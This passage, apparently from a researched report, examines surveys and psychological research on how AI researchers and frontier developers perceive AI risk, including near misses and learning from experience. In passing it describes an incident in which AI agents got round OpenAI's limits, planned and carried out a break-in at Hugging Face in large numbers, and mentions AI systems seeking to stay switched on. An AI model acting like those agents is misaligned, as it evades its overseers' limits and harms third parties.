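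The differences between the groups were small compared with the variation within them. Most of the experts worked in Germany, and 62 of the 119 described themselves as well-informed or as having basic knowledge, not as experts. The study is reasonable evidence that academics who know AI are calmer about it than the public, but it has little bearing on people who train frontier models.

### Top worries and stated odds

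O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and got 4,260 usable replies, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote an answer. Only 3.4% named existential risk, the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) were all more common.

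The 3% figure excludes some related fears. The team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and loss of human agency (1.0%). One answer could fall into up to three categories, so these figures may overlap. Even without overlap, the five categories would total only 12%.

Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that about the same share of researchers in industry and academia named existential risk. Industry researchers were more likely than academics to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%).

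AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked for probabilities instead. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task. The mean was 9%, and 38% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more. Three other questions asked more directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the median answers were 5% or 10%.

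AI Impacts' figure of a 5% chance of extinction is compatible with University College London's finding that 3% of researchers name extinction as their main worry. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts measured how likely researchers think extinction is, while the University College London question comes closer to measuring felt risk, although it shows only which worry ranks first, not how strong any of them is. Together, the results look like the gap between knowing about a danger and feeling it, but because the surveys questioned different people, they are only weak evidence that the same researchers have both attitudes.

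The 5% figure may also be less reliable than it seems. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it included examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, but a few may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

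Critics of the AI Impacts survey suspect that worried people are more likely to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined after reading the questions, which he thought took the viewpoint of people who fear doom. AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a good answer to the general worry. The invitation did not mention risk, 15% of those invited took part, and respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. People with a strong interest in AI risk therefore cannot be what produces that figure. (The response rate for the survey from University College London was about 4%.)

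The surveys from before and after ChatGPT are the closest thing here to a test of how surprising progress affects researchers in general. In summer 2022, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. By October 2023, that date had moved to 2047. Their estimates of the chance of extremely bad outcomes did not rise. The median stayed at 5%, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, became more alarmed in 2023 as they shortened their forecasts. Either they were unusual, or surprise at progress alarms only some researchers while others take it as good news.

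AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With practical countermeasures, the number fell to five, including dangerous capabilities as well as weapons and cyberattacks. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, which is a far lower bar than extinction, so these figures do not show that experts judge the risk to be higher than in 2023.

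### Familiarity with safety arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, most of them academics. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of the statements show the main pattern. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

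| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, and safety researchers differed sharply from both, but the groups were tiny. All nine averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered. Most of them were probably from the same Cambridge fellowship. The industry averages fit a group of 14. Field did not separate frontier staff from other engineers, and splitting a group of 14 would have revealed little.

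Many respondents did not know the ideas behind the worry. One is instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The difference was clearer for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

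Field infers that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The reverse is at least as plausible, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. AI Impacts also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher odds of extremely bad outcomes, but the cause could again run in either direction.

The survey also included an experiment that could have helped settle the direction. Each respondent read one of four texts and rated the nine statements again. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's text explained why AI systems might pursue the wrong goals, Bill Joy's warned about powerful technologies in general, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's described a dramatic near future. The fourth, for comparison, was an ordinary news article from *WIRED* that did not mention existential risk. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but none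 changed people's views by a statistically significant amount. One reader complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It does count against a large one, because even a sample this small should have shown some sign if a few pages of argument were enough to make a sceptic worried.

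### Talk on LessWrong after ChatGPT

A study of LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about AI risk for more than a decade, tested whether new models change the discussion. The researchers collected 884 posts from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They sorted the posts by whether they leaned towards abstract risk, such as a future superintelligence that destroys humanity, or tangible risk, such as criminals using existing models to write malware. To do this, a program compared each post with 32 example sentences of each kind. In a check of 40 posts, its labels matched those of human readers 85% of the time.

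The share of posts leaning towards tangible risk rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% after. The discussion moved the same way after GPT-4, but by less, and that result disappeared when the researchers kept only the posts they could classify most confidently. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so their effects are hard to separate.

Real systems evidently gave the forum something concrete to discuss. The study doesn't show whether they made anyone more afraid, because it measured only the topics people discussed. If ChatGPT had newly convinced someone that superintelligence would kill everyone, their post about it would have counted as abstract risk, however frightened they were. Most of the forum's users are not frontier developers, though many work in computing.

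### Are senior staff more worried?

Axios reported Samuel Marks's claim that, among staff at frontier AI companies, more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Marks leads work on scalable oversight and knows many of these people, but he probably knows his colleagues in safety better than the rest. He could mean that senior employees estimate the risk to be higher or that they feel more worried about it.

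The closest survey result suggests that people closer to AI are not more worried. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes. But a senior professor may never have seen an unreleased frontier model, so Marks could be right about AI companies even if seniority makes no difference in universities.

Worry may not rise or fall steadily with closeness to AI. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed, who use it without seeing how it is made. In a 2023 poll of American voters, the third who had tried AI were generally less concerned about it than those who had not. When Grace and colleagues compared the poll with their own results, AI researchers seemed about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it. This fits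 a pattern in which a little contact with AI, but not deeper involvement, calms people, though the comparison is only suggestive because the questions differed.

O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support MacKenzie. But they mainly compared researchers with the public, whereas a proper test would compare people who train models with people who only build on them.

Testing Marks's claim would require an anonymous survey of all staff at several frontier companies, run by an outside body so that managers could not see individual answers. It would need to record each person's seniority, team, start date, shareholding and access to unreleased models, and ask separately how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they worry about one. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatures cannot replace such a survey because the list leaves out everyone who declined to sign.

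### Why one survey cannot show a change

Even if such a survey confirmed that senior staff worry more, it would not show that their experience had made them worried. Suppose a company hired 100 people in its early years, 60 of whom were already worried about AI, and later hired another 400, of whom 100 were worried. If the early hires now have the senior jobs and nobody has changed their mind, a survey would show that 60% of senior staff and 25% of junior staff are worried, which is the pattern Marks describes.

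Throughout the field, people choose which groups to join partly by how worried they are, and the effect can be large. At a February 2026 summit for people who work on existential risk, the median estimate among 59 attendees was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had simply chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer to a similar question before the event was between 40% and 60%. The comparable figure for AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. Differences in wording and date explain part of the gap, but people interested in the subject can clearly give very high estimates without ever having trained a model.

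Resignations can hide an increase in worry from surveys of current staff. Suppose that 20 out of 100 developers are worried when they start work, and another 20 become worried because of what they see there. If half of the 40 worried developers then resign, as Coxon did, 20 of the remaining 80 are worried, or 25%. Comparing them with new hires, 20% of whom are worried, would show a difference of only five percentage points, even though experience had doubled the number of worried people.

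Pay also complicates the comparison. Employees with shares in an AI company have a financial reason to believe that the technology will turn out well, and that reason grows with seniority if senior staff hold more shares. This could help explain why researchers at firms more often say that the public worries too much. Engineers who watch models fail every day might say the same for better reasons, and the surveys provide no way to distinguish the two explanations. If Marks is right that concern still rises with seniority, money is unlikely to explain the rise.

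Frontier staff may also have better evidence. Axios' reporters cited the staff's access to unreleased models as a reason to take their warnings seriously. A developer who has seen a more capable model could reasonably give a higher estimate of risk than an academic who has not, without being more emotional about it. The surveys also describe reactions to much weaker models and predate the break-in at Hugging Face, since AI Impacts' published figures come from 2023 and University College London's from 2024.

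Questioning the same people repeatedly, including those who change jobs, would avoid most of these problems. None of the surveys described here did that with developers. AI Impacts has asked almost identical questions since 2016, but it invites whoever has published recently, so a shift in its averages could reflect new respondents as well as changed minds. *Introducing LEAP* describes the closest design, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its questions include how fellow panellists will describe the pace of AI progress in 2030. Such a panel could show whether experience changes felt risk if it included enough frontier developers and asked them how worried they were both before and after the next serious incident.

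## Why can first-hand experience change feeling when arguments did not?

A few pages of argument did not measurably change the views of Field's readers, but several developers say that something they saw at work changed theirs. One possible reason is that an incident changes how people rate a hazard on the characteristics associated with dread. Another is that people weigh rare events differently when they learn about them from experience than when they read the odds. Both ideas come from research on other hazards or on small gambles for money. The research on gambles better explains why most developers might stay calm than why a few become alarmed.

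### How AI work might change the ratings

Nobody appears to have published developers' ratings of AI on the nine psychometric characteristics, so the table below is inference. It shows which way each kind of experience should push a developer's ratings.

| Characteristic | Building a model | Watching it misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| Control | More controllable: the developer picks the data, sets limits and can stop a run | Less controllable: the model has got round a limit |
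| Newness | Older, as the work becomes routine | Newer, if nobody has seen the behaviour before |
| Immediacy | Little change: serious harm still belongs to future models | More immediate: something has already gone wrong |
| Catastrophic potential | Either way: ordinary bugs spoil one task at a time, but growing abilities make large-scale harm easier to picture | Higher, if many copies fail together |
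| Knowledge | Better known, at least to the developer | Less known, if experts failed to predict it |

The Hugging Face break-in fits nearly every entry in the right-hand column. The agents got round OpenAI's limits and attacked in large numbers, and OpenAI did not realise for days that they were its own. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Elke Weber (2006) argues that lack of control and catastrophic consequences set off people's emotional warning system. If so, the break-in should have affected dread most.

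The effect of immediacy is less clear. In the psychometric paradigm, delayed harm counts towards unknown risk, so a failure that happens today should make the hazard seem less unknown. But a danger also feels worse when it is closer in time, so an immediate failure could make the hazard seem both less unknown and more frightening.

Some evidence supports the calming effect of routine contact, but it comes from AI's users rather than its builders. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) cite a meta-analysis in which people who were more familiar with narrow AI, meaning AI for specific tasks, saw less risk in it. In a survey that Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) report in *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI*, people who had tried ChatGPT were more likely than others to move from being undecided about AI in healthcare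 to seeing benefits.

### AI in the Basel Risk Norms

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, introduced the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, vaccination and nuclear energy. The raters were all native English speakers recruited online. 1,506 people each judged how risky or safe 100 items were, on a scale from −100 to 100, and another 2,360 each rated 20 items on the nine characteristics.

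AI's current position on the map of dread and unknown risk is uncertain. The article reports patterns across the whole list and gives no separate score for AI. Even a separate score would be old, because the last ratings came in on 10 October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The German survey by Brauner and colleagues is more recent, but it did not use the nine characteristics.

A single score captured most of the variation in the nine ratings and correlated at 0.82 with judged risk. Dread and lethality were closely related to that score. Newness and lack of knowledge, which the older studies placed on a separate dimension, were related to it at least as strongly as to the second score. Hussain and colleagues suspect that two dimensions oversimplify how people see a large range of risks. If they are right, it would be a mistake to treat the changes in control and knowledge in the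 table above as independent influences on a developer's fear.

They also predicted judged risk without the nine characteristics, using free associations, the words people say come to mind when given a cue word. Associations alone accounted for 74.9% of the differences in judged risk between items, the nine ratings for 81.8%, and the two together for 91.0%. So associations contain information about judged risk that the standard ratings miss. A break-in could change what a developer associates with the words "AI agent" without giving them a new argument. This is a guess, because the data compare different risks, not the same person's judgments before and after an incident.

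### Learning the odds and seeing the outcomes

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the second idea with vaccination. Parents who look up the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has seizures. Doctors can read the same figures, but they have also vaccinated many children, and few of them have seen either reaction. If people weigh a rare event according to how they learned about it, doctors and parents can disagree even though they have the same numbers. The difference between choices made from stated probabilities and choices made from outcomes one has seen is called the description–experience gap.

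To measure it, the researchers used six choices, each between two options, and had 100 students at the Technion in Haifa make three each. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons on a screen. Each click on a button drew an outcome at random from that option, with no money at stake, and students could click as often as they liked. They then picked the button they wanted to draw from for real money, at two cents a point.

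| Option with the higher average payoff | Other option | Chose the higher average after reading the odds | Chose it after clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
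| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. All six differences were in the direction expected if students who learned from experience gave the rare outcome too little weight, although the difference for the second choice was not statistically significant.

The third choice is most like a safety decision, since it sets a small certain loss against a 10% chance of a large one. Only 36% of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who clicked. The clicking students' choices depended heavily on how often they happened to see the large loss. Twelve of the 25 saw it less often than its probability implied, and all twelve gambled. The other thirteen saw it at least as often as expected, and six of them gambled.

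Small samples are the main reason that students saw too few rare events. The median student clicked 15 times per choice, or about seven times per button. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of a loss, each should expect two losses on average, but about 392 people will see fewer than two, 285 will see exactly two, and 323 will see more. In the experiment, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected.

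Recency, the tendency to give the latest outcomes more weight, may add to the effect, because a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes someone has seen. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of the choices, while those in the first half predicted only 59%.

### What remains when the sample is fair

Someone who has never seen a loss and gambles accordingly is not necessarily reasoning badly. Fox and Hadar (2006) therefore asked how much of the gap was sampling error, which is statistical rather than psychological. Others thought sampling error did not explain the whole gap, as Barron and Ursino (2013) argued in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions: Beyond Sample Error*.

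The best evidence on the dispute comes from *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), which pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap was real but much smaller than in the first experiment, at 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, and about 7.5 when both options were gambles. When people decided for themselves how much to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials.

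Unrepresentative samples are a large part of the explanation for the gap, but Wulff and colleagues conclude that fairer samples only reduce it. Their figures don't show by how much. Studies that had cut or removed sampling error still found an average gap of 14.8 points, ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. That is less than the 20 points for choices between a gamble and a sure thing but more than the overall average, and the studies used different mixtures of gambles. The researchers also looked at individual trials in which the frequency a person had seen was within a tenth of the true probability. Six gambles had enough of these trials to analyse, and the gap remained in five.

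Recency appeared when participants chose when to stop sampling, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. One explanation is that people tend to stop soon after a striking outcome, which would make the last outcomes look influential even if nobody had forgotten the earlier ones.

### A failure in one run out of twenty

The same arithmetic applies to AI models. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 5% of its runs, and 100 developers watch ten runs each. Each developer has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of seeing no failure, so about 60 developers will see none, 31 or 32 will see one, and the rest will see more. The observed failure rate is 0% for the first group, 10% for those who saw one failure and at least 20% for the others. The average across all 100 developers is about 5%, although no single developer observed that rate.

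A developer would need to watch 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 20 runs, and about 30,000 runs for one that happens once in 10,000. Most people who learn only from their own experience will therefore treat a rare failure as absent until it happens to them.

They may then overreact. Weber argues that rare events worry people less than they should on average, but more than they should in the few cases where they occur. She describes a form of learning in which people keep updating an impression and give recent events more weight. A simple version would be:

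new impression = 0.8 × old impression + 0.2 × latest run

Suppose each run moves a developer's impression of the failure rate 0.2 of the way toward the latest outcome, with a failure counted as 1 and a clean run as 0. (The 0.2 is arbitrary, and a different value would make the swings larger or smaller.) A developer who has seen only clean runs has an impression of 0. One failure raises it to 0.2, four times an assumed true rate of 0.05. After seven more clean runs it is down to about 0.04, slightly below the true rate, and it keeps falling until the next failure. If fear works like this, alarm after a single incident should fade when nothing similar follows.

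However, the experiments measured choices, not fear. Hertwig and colleagues inferred from students' choices how much weight they gave to rare events, and the students may have felt no dread about losing 64 cents. Weber added the link from choices to worry.

### Why years of argument might not alarm anyone

Taken at face value, the description–experience gap predicts the opposite of what Altman described. The students who read the odds gave rare outcomes more weight than the students who clicked. By analogy, people who know AI's dangers only from arguments should worry more than people who work with models every day, unless the people working with models have just seen something go wrong. This could help explain why academics who know AI are calmer about it than the public, but not why someone could know the argument for years without feeling afraid.

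Part of the answer may be that arguments about AI are very unlike the descriptions in these experiments. The students got exact odds and sums of money, whereas someone who reads about AI takeover gets odds that experts dispute and an outcome that has never happened. Weber points out that people also ignore some described risks altogether, for example when they turn down subsidised flood insurance. She suggests that whether people give a described risk too much weight or none may depend on how much dread it evokes. This was a conjecture in 2006, and the closest support she cited was Rottenstreich and Hsee's study of how much people would pay to avoid electric shocks.

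Her main subject was climate change, which she thought failed to alarm most people for related reasons. In her account, people come to feel at risk through personal exposure to harm, usually repeated, or, less effectively, by thinking about statistics from experts. In 2006 few Americans had noticed any harm from climate change, so most had only the statistics. Those who pictured a gradual rise in temperature could also regard the risk as familiar and controllable, since they could in principle "move from Miami to Vancouver". Only rapid, catastrophic change seemed likely to cause a strong emotional reaction.

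Weber gave three reasons why climate scientists worried more than the public. Some had seen the effects of climate change in the Arctic or on Pacific islands, they had better data, and they were trained to rely on analysis. All three have counterparts among staff at frontier AI companies, who see models misbehave, have access to unreleased systems, and in many cases were already convinced by the arguments when they took the job. If these staff worry more than other people, experience is only one possible cause.

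One of Weber's own examples shows that a description can be enough to change feeling. In an experiment, Argentine farmers rated their worry about the weather, politics and prices from 0 to 10, once without a seasonal forecast and once with a forecast of unfavourable La Niña conditions. Their worry about the weather was significantly higher with the forecast, although no bad weather had arrived. The forecast concerned their own crops in the coming season, which made it far more concrete than a projection for 2050. An argument about AI may have to be just as specific to frighten a developer.

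The farmers' worry about politics fell at the same time, although the political situation had not changed. Weber took this as a sign that people have a "finite pool of worry". Worry about AI does not seem to fit that idea. DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, describes three online experiments in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 Americans and Britons different accounts of AI's risks. Dramatic warnings about the future did not reduce participants' concern about present problems such as job losses and discrimination.

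### What happened when people experienced the weather

Weber expected a flood or hurricane to alarm people only if they connected it with climate change. Later field studies suggest that this condition matters. Lorraine Whitmarsh (2008), in *Are flood victims more concerned about climate change than other people?*, found that flood victims in southern England thought about climate change much as their neighbours did. But Spence, Poortinga and colleagues (2011) surveyed 1,822 people across Britain and found more concern among those who had experienced flooding. Howe, Marlon and colleagues (2019) reviewed 73 papers in *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* and called the evidence mixed, with some support for a weak effect.

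A weak effect makes sense if people who experience a flood do not connect it with climate change. Weber (2010), in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, describes climate change as a slow shift in average conditions that is hard to detect from personal experience. Developers also had to interpret the Hugging Face break-in. Those who blame poor security or supervision can learn about the incident in detail and become more worried about passwords than about AI. Others are struck by how the agents behaved, as in the *Personal Statement*. The same event could therefore alarm one developer and not another, even if both were equally close to it.

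In a laboratory study by Dutt and Gonzalez, people made choices about climate risks. Those who read descriptions took more risks when the consequences came later or cost less, but timing and cost had no such effect on those who learned from experience. If that carries over to AI, experience might also correct the tendency to discount a danger because it seems far off.

### Psychological distance

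Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's theory explains more generally why distant dangers feel unreal. It holds that people think about events in the far future abstractly and about events close to them concretely. Weber adds that concrete thoughts come with emotional associations that abstract ones mostly lack. For example, someone invited to speak at a conference in two years thinks about the honour, but a few days beforehand they think about packing and catching an early train. Likewise, a message board on which agents plan an attack gives developers something more concrete to think about than "loss of control over advanced AI".

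Consistent results come from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which people clearly distinguished abstract scenarios from tangible problems and worried more about the tangible ones, according to the University of Zurich. But present harms and human extinction also differ in how likely people think they are, so distance may not be the cause of the difference in worry. Meier et al. (2026) link emotional distance from AI's risks to passive acceptance of the technology, but their study was exploratory, and they call the results preliminary because it was so small.

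The evidence for the theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. A 2015 meta-analysis by Soderberg and colleagues found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstract thinking. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and concluded that earlier work had substantially overestimated both the evidence and the size of the effect. Even if distance does make thinking more abstract, separate evidence would be needed to show that abstract thinking weakens fear. A change in distance is a plausible description of what happened to some developers, but it is not well established as a cause.

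### Are developers like people drawing from a deck?

Laboratory findings about learning from experience apply only partly to AI developers. Most of these studies use what Olschewski et al. (2023), in *The Future of Decisions From Experience*, call a simplified task, in which people choose between two options and get numbers as feedback. Developers seldom get a number, and have to decide whether a strange line in a log is a failure, a bug in the test or nothing.

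The odds behind each button also stay fixed during an experiment, whereas AI models change every few months. A thousand runs of last year's model without an incident are weak evidence about this year's, which may be able to do things the old one could not. Weber notes that giving more weight to recent events is useful when circumstances change. A developer who reacts strongly to the latest incident may therefore be responding sensibly, even though the same habit would cause mistakes in the experiment.

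The choice that companies face also differs from the ones with the largest gap in the meta-analysis, which were between a gamble and a sure thing. Many of those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" think it is also dangerous for one company to stop alone, so neither option has a known, modest downside. The gap was much smaller when both options were risky.

Some of the experiences developers describe, such as the changes in Cloud's daily work, weren't rare. The research on rare events covers little about such cases, except that people who learn from experience tend to give common events too much weight. Altman's case differs from the experiments in another way. He received a description, but it was of something that had happened rather than something that might happen.

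The largest difference is that nobody can sample the outcome the most worried developers fear. A student who keeps clicking will eventually see the loss of 32 points, but a developer can see only smaller failures and needs an argument to connect them with a catastrophe. That may be why some of the people most affected by the summer's incidents, such as Altman and the author of the *Personal Statement*, already knew the argument well. For them, an incident could turn a premise they had accepted or doubted into something they had seen. A colleague who had never taken the argument seriously might have read a report of the same incident as a story about computer security.

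## When does experience make people feel safer than they are?

Incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are rare. On most days, a developer's models do roughly what they should, or fail in ways that only waste time. People who have similarly uneventful experience with other hazards usually become less worried. This can be reasonable, because they may have learned that the hazard is smaller than outsiders think. They feel safer than they are only if their worry falls further than the evidence justifies. Nearly all the research concerns hazards other than AI, and the one AI experiment tested users rather than developers.

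### Living with a hazard

In *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* (1993), Mika Kivimäki and Raija Kalimo asked 428 employees of a nuclear power plant the same questions that earlier surveys had asked the public and industrial workers. The employees thought nuclear plants were safer and a serious accident less likely than the public did. They saw no more risk in their own jobs than workers in other industries saw in theirs.

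Familiarity may explain this, but plant workers also know more about reactors, and fear affects who joins and leaves, as it does at AI companies. In the same survey, workers who thought a serious accident was more likely tended to be less committed to their employer.

Torbjørn Rundmo surveyed workers on Norwegian oil installations twice, with 915 replies in 1990 and 1,138 in 1994. According to *Risk perception and safety in Norwegian offshore workers*, significantly fewer felt at risk in 1994. They may have felt safer because they were safer. More of them were also satisfied with the safety and emergency measures, and perceived risk was correlated with accidents and with the state of safety on the installations. But they may also have got used to the danger, or their memory of the Piper Alpha explosion may have faded. It killed 167 people on a British platform in July 1988, two years before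 the first survey and six before the second.

Kathryn Mearns, Rhona Flin and their colleagues ran a matching survey of 622 workers on six British platforms (Fleming, Flin and colleagues, 1998, *Risk Perceptions of Offshore Workers on UK Oil and Gas Platforms*). In related work on British installations, the group found that most workers felt safe, but attitudes to safety varied with seniority, occupation, age, shift and whether a worker had been involved in an accident.

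People who come through a flood unharmed often expect to escape harm in the next one too (Wachinger, Renn and colleagues, 2013). *The Risk Perception Paradox*, their review of studies of floods, earthquakes, wildfires and other natural hazards, found that personal experience and trust in the authorities had the largest effects on how people perceived risk. But many who perceived a high risk still did nothing to prepare. Some accept the danger because they like living by the river, some expect the authorities to protect them, and others lack the money or other means to prepare. An engineer who assumes that the safety team is handling a problem is in much the same position as a householder who relies on a dyke for protection.

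### Half an hour with ChatGPT

Surveys of workers cannot separate the effect of experience from differences in who takes the job, but a randomised experiment can. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia ran one in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age UK adults with ChatGPT accounts (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged 504 people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The whole survey took about 28 minutes.

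Using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their jobs or more negative about AI, although the researchers had publicly registered a prediction that it would do both. People who used it were no more likely to expect to lose their job within five years, whether to a machine or to someone better with technology. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see benefits in AI, for people like themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it.

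The drop in concern about humanity is odd, because rewriting an email gives people almost no evidence about whether AI threatens humanity. The affect heuristic could explain the drop if liking the tool lowered people's estimates of all its risks, but Haslberger and colleagues did not test this.

The average effect on job fears also combines opposite shifts in different groups. Among people without a degree, 6% of those who worked unaided expected to lose their job to someone with better technological skills, compared with 14% of those who used ChatGPT. Among women, the figure was 13% without ChatGPT and 7% with it. The subgroups were small, so these differences may not replicate. ChatGPT users also became more supportive of government retraining programmes, which the researchers interpret as concern for other people's jobs.

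Nothing went wrong during the tasks, and the researchers measured attitudes only minutes later. The result shows that a short, successful encounter with a fairly weak model can reassure people about AI in general. The researchers did not test the effect of years of work with stronger models that sometimes misbehave.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but, partly by luck, did not. It is evidence that something is wrong, but it also ends well, so people can take it as either a warning or a reassurance.

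Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested what people learn from near misses. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners, for example by not investigating a possible design flaw. The story had three versions, which differed only in the outcome. In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be. In the third, the sun was in the wrong place and the spacecraft was lost. Participants, including those from NASA, rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and significantly lower after the failure.

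In another set of experiments, participants operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive through a forecast sandstorm. They read that a severe storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier storms that the rover had come through undamaged. Both groups accepted the 40% figure. Dillon, Tinsley and their colleague Peter Madsen later reported in *Harvard Business Review* that about three-quarters of the group that knew about the near misses drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

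So the near misses made people feel less at risk without making them judge the risk to be lower. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that this reflects the split between fast, instinctive feeling and slower analysis.

The drivers could have been right to continue if the 40% reflected uncertainty about their wheels. Suppose the wheels were equally likely to be fragile, with a 70% chance of failing in a storm, or sturdy, with a 10% chance. Fragile wheels would survive three storms 2.7% of the time (0.3³), and sturdy ones 72.9% of the time (0.9³). After three storms without damage, the wheels would be about 96% likely to be sturdy, and the chance of failure in the next storm would be about 12%. A good record can therefore justify driving on, but someone who reasons this way should also lower their estimate, and the participants kept saying 40%.

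Expertise does little to stop near misses from making people feel safer. In 2011, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin offered flood insurance to members of the public and to specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. Newswise reports that in both groups, people who had experienced a near miss in the experiment bought less insurance than people who had not, and some bought none. People who had experienced a near miss were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

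### Why one near miss calms and another alarms

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, attribute the difference to how people interpret a near miss. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take bigger risks next time, but this effect disappears when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise.

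In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" from "vulnerable" near misses. The labels describe how people interpret an event more than the event itself. Two neighbours may come through the same hurricane with their roofs intact, but if one also notices that a falling tree missed the bedroom by a metre, that neighbour is more likely to leave before the next storm.

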